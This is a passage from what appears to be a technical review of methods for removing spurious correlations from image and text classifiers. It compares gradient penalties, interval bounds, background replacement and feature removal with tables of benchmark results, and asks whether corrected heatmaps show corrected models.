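Heo and colleagues compared the methods on four image data sets. One was a much harder version of Decoy-MNIST, which they made because all the methods did equally well on the 2017 version. In the 2017 version, a gray square covered 16 of the 784 pixels. In theirs, the decoy fills half of the image, its color reveals the digit, and the two halves swap places at random. In the test images, the decoy indicates a wrong digit.

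Plant contains photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, and the masks cover the nutrient solution behind the leaf. Its test images have a uniform background in the average color. ISIC contains images of 2,282 cancerous and 19,372 non-cancerous skin lesions, and about half of the non-cancerous ones have a colorful patch beside the lesion. Salient-ImageNet provides masks for photographs of objects and animals, and the experiments use six of its classes with around 600 images.

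For Salient-ImageNet, the table reports relative core sensitivity, which compares the accuracy lost when noise covers the core region with the accuracy lost when it covers the rest of the image. The maximum is 100, and higher values mean less dependence on the irrelevant region. The other columns give average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy. On Decoy-MNIST and Plant, the groups are the classes.

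| Training | Decoy-MNIST | ISIC | Plant | Salient-ImageNet (accuracy / core sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 / 10.5 | 77.3 / 55.9 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 96.4 / 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 88.3 / 52.5 |
| Random noise | 29.5 / 19.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 | 76.3 / 64.5 | – |
| Worst-case search | 67.6 / 51.4 | 78.7 / 64.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 93.8 / 58.7 |
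| Interval bounds | 68.1 / 47.6 | 75.1 / 64.2 | 76.6 / 73.8 | – |
| Search + gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.6 / 67.5 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 94.6 / 65.0 |
| Bounds + gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.0 | 78.4 / 65.2 | 81.7 / 80.1 | – |

Combining the gradient penalty with interval bounds helped most on Decoy-MNIST, where neither approach alone got worst-group accuracy much above 50%. Heo and colleagues examined the networks' gradients to find out why. With the gradient penalty, the typical gradient in the decoy half was only 0.0023, but this was 26% of the gradient in the digit half. With interval bounds, it was 6.7, or 5% of the gradient in the digit half. The penalty had made the network less sensitive to the whole image, while the interval bounds had shifted its sensitivity toward the digit without fully suppressing the decoy. Training with both made the decoy gradient small both in absolute terms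 and relative to the digit gradient.

The gains from combining the two methods were smaller elsewhere. On Plant, adding the gradient penalty to the worst-case search slightly lowered worst-group accuracy, though by less than the variation between runs. In a separate test with strong noise in the leaf backgrounds, the combination reached 50.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 34.8% for the gradient penalty alone and 22.0% for ordinary training. The size of the gain on Decoy-MNIST is somewhat uncertain because a second table in the same work lists the gradient penalty at 64.1% average and 28.1% worst-group accuracy, though the combination is far above both figures.

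### What happens to the cancer images

The ISIC results look different when broken down by group. No cancerous image has a patch, so a model can learn that a patch means "harmless". The last column below is the mean of the two groups without patches.

| Training | Harmless, no patch | Harmless, patch | Cancerous | Mean without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
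| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| Random noise | 62.3 | 97.8 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
| Worst-case search | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| Interval bounds | 68.4 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| Search + gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| Bounds + gradient penalty | 66.6 | 99.6 | 68.9 | 67.8 |

A model that relies on the patch tends to treat its absence as a sign of cancer. This raises accuracy on cancerous images but lowers it on harmless images without a patch. As the model relies less on the patch, accuracy rises on those harmless images and drops on the cancerous ones. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on cancerous images drops by 16 points.

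The patch can't help a model separate the two groups that lack it. On those images, mean accuracy stays between 65% and 70% for every method, and accuracy on the cancerous ones alone varies by 4 to 17 points between runs. Most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy therefore comes from a different balance between missed cancers and false alarms, and there is little sign that the models recognize cancer better. The new balance could be worse for a screening program, where a missed cancer can be fatal.

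Heo and colleagues also tested reliance on the patch directly. They took harmless images with a patch, filled the patch with its average color so that it resembled skin, and measured accuracy again. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with the worst-case search, from 98.5% to 81.6% with interval bounds, and from 99.6% to 82.5% with bounds plus the gradient penalty. These figures vary by up to 17 points between runs, but models trained to ignore changes in the patch still depended on it, probably because removing a whole patch is a larger or different change than any the search had found.

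### Penalizing gradients across a neighborhood

In 2025, Ghitu and colleagues extended the gradient penalty to altered inputs. Their loss penalizes the largest gradient in the marked region anywhere within a chosen distance of the training example. In the example with s, a distance of 0.5 reaches the middle of the step, where the slope is 1.5, so the model can no longer avoid the penalty. If the gradient stays below some δ along the whole path from one input to another, the output can change by at most δ times the length of the path.

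As in perturbation training, they approximated the maximum by random sampling, by a search or by interval bounds, this time on the gradient itself. The interval version had the highest worst-group accuracy on three of these four data sets:

| Data set | Gradient penalty | Perturbation training with interval bounds + gradient penalty | Neighborhood penalty with interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy-MNIST, corner squares | 85.4 | 88.1 | 94.7 |
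| Decoy DERM, skin images with colored squares | 68.3 | 70.1 | 78.1 |
| ISIC | 63.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 |
| Plant | 64.8 | 76.0 | 82.3 |

Random sampling did better on ISIC, with 78.2%, but it reached only 66.5% on Plant, where it varied by 29 points between runs. The search version also worked on larger models. On Salient-ImageNet, it matched the 99.1% accuracy of ordinary training and raised core sensitivity from 48.5 to 68.5.

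In a text experiment, they added the word "spielberg" to every positive film review in the training set and "jonah" to every negative one, then assigned the words at random in the test set. Ordinary training gave 50.0% average accuracy, the gradient penalty 71.4% and the search version 86.8%.

The interval version also has the problem of overly wide ranges. Its accuracy dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers, and they report no results for it on the larger image and text models. On Decoy-MNIST, though, it needed no weight decay, and its accuracy held up until they had removed all the masks. The quality of the masks mattered more than their number. Oversized masks did the most damage because they also suppressed core features, while undersized masks made little difference.

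### Replacing the region altogether

Other recent methods remove or replace the marked content. This avoids two problems, because the change is large enough to get from one value of the spurious feature to another, and the whole region changes together. In an ambiguous set where s always equals c, giving each example a random s while keeping its label produces a balanced set, in which s no longer helps predict the label.

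Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared this approach with penalties on explanations. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three spurious features: a colored square in the corner, a background type that matched the class, or a color cast over the whole image. The feature matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images and was random in the test set. Training on additional copies that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Penalties on input-gradient explanations raised it by at most 1.6. Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the test set, so both figures are close to best-case.

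Removing the background worked best for the corner squares and for strongly correlated backgrounds. It helped much less with the color cast, because the clothing had the same tint and no mask could separate the two. When Dembinsky and colleagues combined all their objectives, the result was often worse than with the best single one, unlike the combinations in the 2023 experiments. However, they didn't tune the combined settings jointly.

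A blank background looks unlike anything the model will process in use, so some methods supply a realistic one. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses a detector to find the object and a generative model to fill the hole left by removing it. The object is then pasted onto another image's filled-in background, chosen at random so that the background type no longer predicts the class. Software draws the masks, so people don't have to mark each image, but each image's background type must still be labeled.

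Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, generated four new backgrounds for each training image from text prompts such as "lake" or "forest". They first trained the network to produce similar internal activations for the same object on different backgrounds, then trained it to classify. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training and 89.6% without the first stage. However, the classification stage used group labels, and the same kind of group-based training reached 91.6% on the original images alone. The generated backgrounds therefore added less than one point, and helped only when combined with the first stage.

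Some spurious features, such as an object's size, have no region to mark. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, worked with microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the correct class depends on the number of cell layers but larger follicles usually belong to one class. Their method uses a generative model to alter each image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, who may be a person, then judges whether the core feature, here the number of cell layers, has changed. If only something irrelevant changed, such as size, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label and retrains the classifier.

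This raised accuracy averaged over groups from 65.9% to 83.9% on the follicles, and from 51.3% to 79.6% on smiling faces with a copyright tag as the spurious feature. The method also worked when the spurious feature matched the label perfectly. In most experiments, though, the teacher was another model that Bender and colleagues had trained on data without the artificial correlation, and such a teacher wouldn't exist in practice. They also tried a human teacher on a simple data set of gray squares. One round of the human's feedback improved the model, while random feedback reduced its accuracy to chance.

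The result also depends on the image generator. On tissue slides from different hospitals, the preferred generator raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, while three alternatives gave no improvement or lowered it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* later found this method the most consistently effective of those it compared, but Bender and Delzer, who helped develop the method, also co-wrote that study. Neither comparison included perturbation training or a gradient penalty on marked pixels, so it is unclear how much the generated images improve on masks when a mask can describe the problem.

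## Does a corrected explanation mean a corrected model?

Replacing part of an image takes editing or a generative model. Other researchers kept the penalty but applied it to a different explanation, hoping to find one that reflects the model's behavior better than the input gradient does. They usually judged the result by accuracy on data where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, and by a heatmap, which is drawn over the image and is brightest where the explanation assigns the most importance. When the marked region goes dark, the model may still be using it. If the heatmap were a reliable check, it would be convenient, since it needs neither group labels nor special test data.

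### Other explanations to penalize

Contextual decomposition splits a model's output into a part that comes from a chosen region of the input and a part that comes from everything else. The marked values start in one part, β, and all other values in the other, γ. Each layer processes the two parts so that they always add up to the layer's ordinary output. At the end, β(x) + γ(x) gives the usual class scores, and β(x) is the contribution of the marked region. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the gradient penalty with

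λ Σ_i Σ_S ‖β(x_i,S) − e_i,S‖₁

where i runs over the examples, S runs over the marked regions, and e is the contribution that a person thinks the region should make. For an irrelevant region, e is zero, so the penalty grows with the absolute size of the region's contribution.

This method can catch some hidden reliance that the gradient penalty misses. The earlier step function, 2·relu(s − 0.25) − 2·relu(s − 0.75), is flat at s = 1, so its gradient there is zero. But s is the only input to its two units, so the usual version of contextual decomposition, which divides each unit's offset in proportion to the two parts, attributes the whole output of 1 to s. The method also needs less computation for large networks. It computes the contribution during the forward pass, so training needs no second differentiation, and researchers can freeze the early layers and train only the last few.

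On the ISIC skin images, Rieger and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On test images without colored patches, AUC rose from 0.87 with ordinary training to 0.89 with the new penalty. Dropping every patched image from the training set gave 0.88, so the penalty added little here. The gradient penalty lowered AUC to 0.75, but memory limits forced them to use small batches and kept them from searching widely for good settings.

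Grad-CAM is a common way of drawing heatmaps for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The last convolutional layer consists of channels, each a coarse map of where some pattern appears. As *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes, the method uses the gradients that reach this layer from the score of a chosen class. Let h_k(p) be the activation of channel k at position p, and let z be the class score. Then

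w_k = average over p of ∂z/∂h_k(p)

heatmap(p) = relu(Σ_k w_k · h_k(p))

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, moved the gradient penalty to this layer. Their loss has the same form as the original, but penalizes gradients with respect to the activations h instead of the pixels. These activations describe larger patterns, such as disease spots on a leaf. But each one typically depends on a wide area of the image, so activations at positions over the leaf, where the penalty doesn't apply, can carry information about the background.

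Schramowski and colleagues tested the method on leaf samples from healthy and fungus-infected sugar beet plants. One network used ordinary color images and another used hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each point. Without the penalty, the hyperspectral network had an accuracy of 99%, but its heatmaps for infected samples highlighted the nutrient gel around the leaf. With the penalty, accuracy was 95% and the heatmaps highlighted the disease spots. To test the model itself, they replaced the background of the test images. The corrected network was more accurate than the original on both backgrounds they tried, so the model had improved along with its heatmaps. It scored 87% against 81% when the background was filled with the average color of the non-leaf areas, and 82% against 50% with the average color of the whole image.

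On the color images, none of the tested settings made the network ignore the background completely. The paper attributes this to what the leaves show in color images. The hyperspectral network recognized infection mostly from wavelengths outside the visible range, which the color images don't contain.

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one of its training examples changed slightly. The full calculation multiplies a mixed second derivative of the loss, taken with respect to the inputs and the weights, by the inverse of a very large matrix. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, left out the matrix and summed the mixed derivatives over the weights. Let u_nd be that sum for input value d of example n, and g_nd the input gradient. Their penalty is

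λ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · u_nd · g_nd)²

On Decoy MNIST, accuracy recovered in fewer passes over the data than with the gradient penalty. But the formula multiplies by g_nd, so this penalty is zero wherever the input gradient is zero. A model that relies on the unwanted feature only through a step in its output between the training values therefore passes this test too.

### Accuracy and explanations in one comparison

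*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, by Friedrich and colleagues, compares these penalties with two other methods. One adds counterexamples, which are copies of training images with random values in the marked region. The other, HINT, rewards the network when its Grad-CAM heatmap highlights a region that people consider relevant. They introduced a wrong-reason score, the percentage of the marked region where the explanation's importance exceeds a threshold. They computed this score for every network with the same three explanation methods, regardless of which one its training had used.

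The table gives accuracy on Decoy FashionMNIST, which has pictures of clothing with the same telltale gray squares as Decoy MNIST, and on ISIC images without patches. The last three columns give wrong-reason scores on ISIC, and lower scores are better.

| Training | Clothing: accuracy | Skin: accuracy | Score, input gradient | Score, Grad-CAM | Score, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.3 | 88.4 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
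| Input gradient penalty | 89.4 | 88.1 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 78.6 | 88.4 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| Influence function penalty | 87.6 | 80.3 | 17.2 | 28.5 | 58.0 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 76.7 | 87.9 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |
| HINT | 58.2 | 87.7 | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 |
| Counterexamples | 87.7 | 87.5 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

On the clothing images, the best methods restored accuracy to 89.1%, the level of a network trained without squares. On the skin images, no method improved accuracy, although most of them improved the explanations. The clearest case is the Grad-CAM penalty, which cut the Grad-CAM score from 35.2 to 0.9 but left accuracy unchanged at 88.4%.

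Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that the methods work even where accuracy doesn't show it. This is possible, because overall accuracy can hide opposite changes in accuracy on harmless and cancerous images. Roughly four-fifths of the patch-free images are harmless, and in the experiments by Heo and colleagues, networks that relied less on the patch gained accuracy on harmless images and lost it on cancerous ones.

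Another of their tests suggests that much of the reliance on the patches remained. They kept the same cancerous images but used harmless images that had patches. The ordinary network scored 93.0% on this set, 4.6 points higher than on the set without patches. The gap was 3.9 points with the Grad-CAM penalty and 6.1 with the input gradient penalty. The patched images may be easier for some other reason, but the Grad-CAM network's gap was only slightly smaller than the ordinary network's, even though its heatmap score was near zero.

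The scores were lowest when the same explanation method was used for both training and testing. On Decoy MNIST, the input gradient penalty reduced the input gradient score from 23.1 to 0.0, but the Grad-CAM score was still 13.3 and the LIME score 32.1. The network's accuracy of 98.8% matched that of a network trained without squares, so the highlighting in the LIME explanations probably reflects errors in LIME more than use of the squares. HINT raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST from 78.9% to 96.6%, but the Grad-CAM score also rose, from 38.7 to 46.8.

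Training time also differed widely in the comparison. Fifty passes over Decoy MNIST took 96 seconds with ordinary training, 492 with the input gradient penalty and 1,009 with influence functions. Shao and colleagues had reported a smaller difference between the two penalties, with times of seven and nine minutes.

### Counting crosses and reading X-rays

People draw conclusions about a model from its explanations. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people a simulated classifier learning a rule about tiny black-and-white images. Its accuracy rose to 100%, but some participants saw explanations that settled on a wrong rule, and they trusted the classifier less.

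Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether such conclusions are sound. They reasoned that if heatmaps show why a model fails on new data, training with masks should improve both the heatmaps and the predictions. They trained an 18-layer image network in six ways. People marked the relevant region in each mask, so the penalties apply to everything outside it.

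Besides ordinary training and the input gradient penalty, they used GradMask, which penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. A method of their own, ActDiff, compares the network's internal activations o for an image with those for a copy in which the pixels outside the relevant region are in random order. It adds this term to the loss:

λ · ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖₂

An adversarial method with a similar aim trains a second network to tell the two sets of activations apart, and trains the main network to make them indistinguishable. The last method simply trains the main network on the copies with shuffled backgrounds.

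They measured localization by taking the most highlighted pixels, as many as the mask contains, and comparing them with the mask. The overlap is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. A perfect match gives 1.

In the synthetic task, each image contains one or two crosses in random positions, and the network must tell how many there are. In the 500 training images, a small box appears in the bottom left corner when there is one cross and in the bottom right when there are two. The box positions are swapped in the test images, so a network that relies entirely on the boxes ranks every pair of one-cross and two-cross images wrongly and has an AUC of 0.

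Ordinary training quickly led to that result. ActDiff and the adversarial method learned to count the crosses, although the adversarial one had trouble converging. The two gradient penalties made training unstable and never reached the best performance, but they stopped the network from relying on the box. With all four methods, the heatmaps moved away from the box, and individual runs with greater overlap tended to have higher AUC. Training on shuffled backgrounds was an exception, because the network generalized well even though its heatmaps still highlighted the box.

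For the first X-ray task, detecting an enlarged heart, Viviano and colleagues combined images from PadChest and a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. In training, 90% of the patients with this condition came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH. In the test data, the proportions were reversed. Earlier networks trained on such mixtures had often highlighted the patient's shoulder, so the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image.

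The second task was to detect pneumonia. The spurious feature was the view, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images had one view, while in the test data most had the other. The masks were boxes that radiologists had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

The table gives averages over ten runs, with overlap measured on input gradients. The first row is for networks trained and tested on data without the correlation.

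| Training | Hospital task: AUC | Hospital task: overlap | View task: AUC | View task: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no correlation | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled backgrounds | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Input gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

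In the hospital task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both overlap and AUC. Overlap rose well above the 0.48 of the network trained without the correlation, but AUC stayed about 0.2 below that network's, so someone comparing only the heatmaps would choose a model with lower AUC. Shuffling the backgrounds gave the highest AUC of the runs trained with the correlation, but slightly less overlap than ordinary training.

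The two measures diverged further in the view task, where ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while overlap fell from 0.10 to 0.08. Overlap also fell from 0.05 to 0.02 with integrated gradients, an explanation method that averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. With occlusion, another explanation method, which blanks out one part of the image at a time, it fell from 0.08 to 0.04.

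GradMask had the best overlap in the view task, matching the network trained without the correlation, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. This was still a large improvement on 0.20. A network that relies on the view ranks most pairs wrongly when the correlation reverses, so the increase suggests that the network relied less on the view but hadn't learned to recognize pneumonia.

The poor results of the input gradient penalty are weak evidence about the method, because the penalty was almost switched off. In both X-ray tasks, the search for a penalty weight ended at 0.0001, the lowest value allowed. Ross and colleagues had mostly used a weight of 1,000.

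The other gains depended partly on the validation data, in which Viviano and colleagues had also reversed the correlation. They repeated the experiments with validation data that had the same correlation as the training data, setting every penalty weight to 1. ActDiff's AUC in the view task was then 0.33, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. In the hospital task, shuffled backgrounds (0.78) and GradMask (0.74) still did better than ordinary training (0.64). They recommend validation data from a different environment, which can expose a correlation that no one has identified. They also caution that their data sets were small, the shifts were large and artificial, and all the real images were medical.

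### The same gains from random cues

A rise in accuracy can also seem to show that a model has learned from people's annotations when the annotations made no difference. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, checked for this in visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers a written question about an image. In their main benchmark, VQA-CP v2, the more common answer to yes/no questions is "no" in the training set and "yes" in the test set. A network that learns the answer frequencies and ignores the image therefore does badly on the test set.

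The study examined HINT and a related method, SCR. Both use gradients to measure how sensitive an answer is to each region of the image. HINT penalizes the network when its ranking of regions differs from a human ranking. SCR penalizes it when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. Both methods had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points, and researchers had credited the gains to the networks relying on the right regions.

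Shrestha and colleagues trained the same networks with wrong cues. In one version, they subtracted the human importance scores from 1, so the least relevant regions had the highest scores. In two others, they used random scores, which were fixed in one and redrawn on every pass through the data in the other. Without any cues, accuracy was 40.1%.

| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
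| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn each pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between the cues were not statistically significant. The human cues had some effect on the explanations. With HINT, the correlation between the network's sensitivities and human importance scores was 0.10, compared with 0.01 for the original network and about zero with irrelevant cues. But accuracy was the same with human or irrelevant cues. Even with human cues, the most sensitive region was among the three most relevant ones in only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

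The improvement came almost entirely from yes/no questions. HINT with human cues raised accuracy on these from 41.1% to 65.2%, but only from 12.0% to 13.8% on questions about numbers, which often require finding and counting objects. Training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points across the HINT and SCR runs. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss terms kept the networks from fitting the training set's answer frequencies, and that this helped because the test set's frequencies were different. On a data set whose frequencies did not change between training and test, all the versions lowered accuracy.

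To test this, they replaced the cues with a term that contains no information about images and pushes the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, toward zero. Applying it to just 1% of the training examples raised accuracy to 48.9%.

The control shows that the content of the human cues didn't produce the gain. Masks may still help on other tasks, because the spurious feature in this benchmark is in the question rather than in a region of the image that people could mark. Friedrich and colleagues ran a similar control on images with gray squares, using masks that covered neither the squares nor the objects. On the clothing images, the input gradient penalty gained 31.1 points with correct masks and 1.4 with the meaningless masks, so the annotations mattered there.

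Contextual decomposition did much worse in the same test. Its gain on the clothing images was 18.4 points with correct masks and 12.2 with meaningless ones, and its gain on Decoy MNIST was 18.2 with correct masks and 17.8 with meaningless ones. Most of the gain on both datasets therefore didn't depend on what people marked. This also makes the two-point rise in AUC on the skin images harder to interpret, since Rieger and colleagues didn't report a test with wrong masks.

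*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that evaluations of this kind underestimate how much visual cues can help. For many questions, the image features supplied to the network lack the information needed for the answer, so no cue could help. The cues can also be inaccurate. In GQA, another question-answering data set, matching cues to objects by location gives an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question, while matching by meaning gives 2.6, so more than half of the objects matched by location are irrelevant. Human cues with this much error would differ less from random cues than accurate ones would. Better cues might have produced a gain that random cues could not match, but that wouldn't change the source of the gains in the 2020 experiments.

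### Why heatmaps and accuracy separate

Like the color cast in the experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, the view of an X-ray isn't confined to a region that a mask could cover. It changes how both the lungs and the shoulders look, so a network can identify the view from pixels inside the box around the pneumonia. Its heatmap will then look correct while its predictions still depend on the view. Viviano and colleagues add that filters learned from the relevant region can respond to similar patterns elsewhere, so a heatmap may highlight the background of an image even when the network generalizes well.

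Rieger and colleagues tried to penalize a feature of this kind. They colored the digits of MNIST so that each class had its own color in training, and inverted the colors for the test. A single pixel carries only color, while shape depends on many pixels together, so they penalized the contributions of individual pixels. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. Guessing would give 10%, so the network had learned something about shape, but it was still wrong on most digits.

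General regularization is another possible cause, and it may have affected the X-ray results too. When Viviano and colleagues allowed smaller penalty weights for ActDiff in the view task, the search settled on a weight below one trillionth, and AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. They suspect that even tiny penalty weights have a strong effect when the masks are small, but a penalty this small can hardly influence training. The gain seems more likely to come from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model and was hundreds of times lower than in ordinary training.

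The explanation methods are also noisy. Viviano and colleagues found the heatmaps from the standard version of their network too noisy to use and had to change its first layers to get clearer ones. Friedrich and colleagues found that different methods sometimes gave opposite explanations for the same network. But noise can't account for all of the X-ray results, because occlusion, which doesn't use gradients, showed the same drop in overlap for ActDiff. Galinkin (2022) points out in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that explanations can also change while a model's predictions stay the same.

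### Using heatmaps to find a known artifact

Heatmaps can still help people find problems. In the sugar beet study, a plant biologist used them to spot the nutrient gel, and replacing the background confirmed that the network depended on it. In a set of photographs with five classes, Schramowski and colleagues found that a network recognized horses partly by a text tag in the corner. After they penalized the network for using the tag, the heatmaps no longer highlighted it. Accuracy fell from 78% to 73%, but the drop doesn't show whether the network got better or worse, because the original network would have scored higher if the tag also appeared in the test photographs.

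Correcting for one artifact can reveal another. When Friedrich and colleagues penalized the colored patches in the skin images, the new heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which they hadn't known were a problem. This example doesn't show whether people generally notice artifacts they aren't looking for.

A bright region in a heatmap is most useful as something to test, because researchers can alter it and measure how the predictions change. A dark region is weaker evidence, because the network may still use it. Friedrich and colleagues show a Decoy MNIST image for which the ordinary network's Grad-CAM heatmap doesn't highlight the gray square, although random squares in the test set had lowered that network's accuracy by about 20 points.

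## How does removing features that people judge spurious work?

Masks and heatmaps mark locations in an input, but some spurious features have no fixed location. A biography can reveal the person's gender anywhere in the text, through a pronoun, a first name or a word like "husband". An annotator could mark those words but would have to do so separately for each biography. Some phrases, such as "his surgical expertise", also reveal both gender and profession.

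A person can instead judge a feature inside the model. If one feature becomes active whenever a text describes a woman, the person can decide once to remove it, and that decision applies to every biography, much as deleting the asthma term applied to every patient in the pneumonia data.

### Why single neurons are hard to judge

The simplest internal features to inspect are neurons, the individual numbers that make up a layer's activations. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, because networks tend to represent a concept as a pattern across many neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and let g and n measure how much female language and how much nursing vocabulary a text contains. If female language adds (0.6, 0.8) to the activations and nursing adds (0.8, 0.6), then

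neuron 1 = 0.6g + 0.8n

neuron 2 = 0.8g + 0.6n

Someone who looked up the texts that activate either neuron would find both biographies of women and articles about nursing. Setting either neuron to zero would remove part of both concepts.

Real neurons can be harder to interpret than that. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) show a neuron from a biography classifier. The neuron responds at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to words with capital letters or numbers. They couldn't tell whether it had more to do with gender or with profession.

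### Disabling features in small text classifiers

An earlier project, *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), let people switch off features in text classifiers small enough to inspect completely. Each classifier had 30 features just before the output layer, and each feature measured how well a text matched certain phrases of two to four words. For every feature, the researchers drew a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most in the training data. Crowd workers then chose the class to which the word cloud was relevant. If the majority chose a different class from the one the feature supported in the model, the researchers disabled the feature.

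With feature values f, output weights W and offsets b, the edited classifier computes

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Q starts as a matrix of ones, and disabling a feature sets its column to zero. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then retrained only W and b on the original data.

One of their tasks was to tell surgeons from nurses, with gender as the spurious feature. The instructions told workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either profession, and their answers disabled about 11 of the 30 features. A measure of the disparity in false positives between men and women dropped from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negatives dropped from 0.338 to 0.149. But the workers had kept features that matched phrases like "she supervises nursing students". When one annotator instead disabled every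 feature whose main phrases included gendered words, the disparities shrank further. Macro F1, an accuracy score that counts both classes equally, fell only from 0.950 to 0.933.

In another task, detecting abusive language, the classifiers tended to label texts about women as abusive. Disabling 12 features based on the workers' choices increased this bias, because many of the remaining features matched phrases that were both abusive and about women. The stricter rule disabled 18 of the 30 features and mostly reduced the bias, but macro F1 fell by 4%.

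Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also used the atheism and Christianity posts from 20 Newsgroups. Their classifiers had learned to associate names such as Keith and Gregg with atheism. Disabling about 14 features lowered macro F1 on the posts from 0.853 to 0.828 but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two topics, where those names didn't help.

### Judging components of an image classifier

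In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) had people judge combinations of neurons in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's last hidden layer has only 2,048 neurons, so many neurons are used for several classes. When earlier researchers judged such neurons one at a time, they labeled some as core features for one class and spurious features for another.

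For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues multiplied every neuron's activation by its weight for that class. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which these products vary most across the class's training images. This splits the score for class k into one contribution per component:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant

One of the hummingbird components, for example, responds to bird feeders, which appear in 15% of the hummingbird training images. A person looked at ten components per class, each shown with five training photographs, heatmaps and a synthetic image that strongly activates the component. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person then checked the results, which left 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

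Their correction, SpuFix, needs no retraining. If S_k is the set of spurious components for class k, the new score is

f_k(x) − Σ_{l in S_k} max(α_l(x), 0)

After the removal, a bird feeder can no longer raise the hummingbird score, but other classes can still use the feature. To test this, Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs that show one of 100 spurious features without the object itself, such as a feeder with no hummingbird. They used AUC to measure how well the class probability separates these photographs from real images of the class. Removing the features raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. They also found matching directions in other networks without new labeling, but the gains there were smaller. For VOLO-D5, one of the more accurate networks, AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.907.

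### What a sparse autoencoder adds

PCA can't find more components than there are neurons, and its components are always at right angles. In the two-neuron example, the directions for female language and nursing point almost the same way, so PCA can't return both.

A sparse autoencoder has neither restriction. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x = Σ_i f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is a fixed direction of length 1, and f_i(x) is the activation of that feature, which is never negative and is usually zero. The vector b is a constant offset, and ε(x) is the error, meaning whatever the other terms fail to reconstruct. If x̂ stands for the reconstruction without the error, training minimizes

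‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

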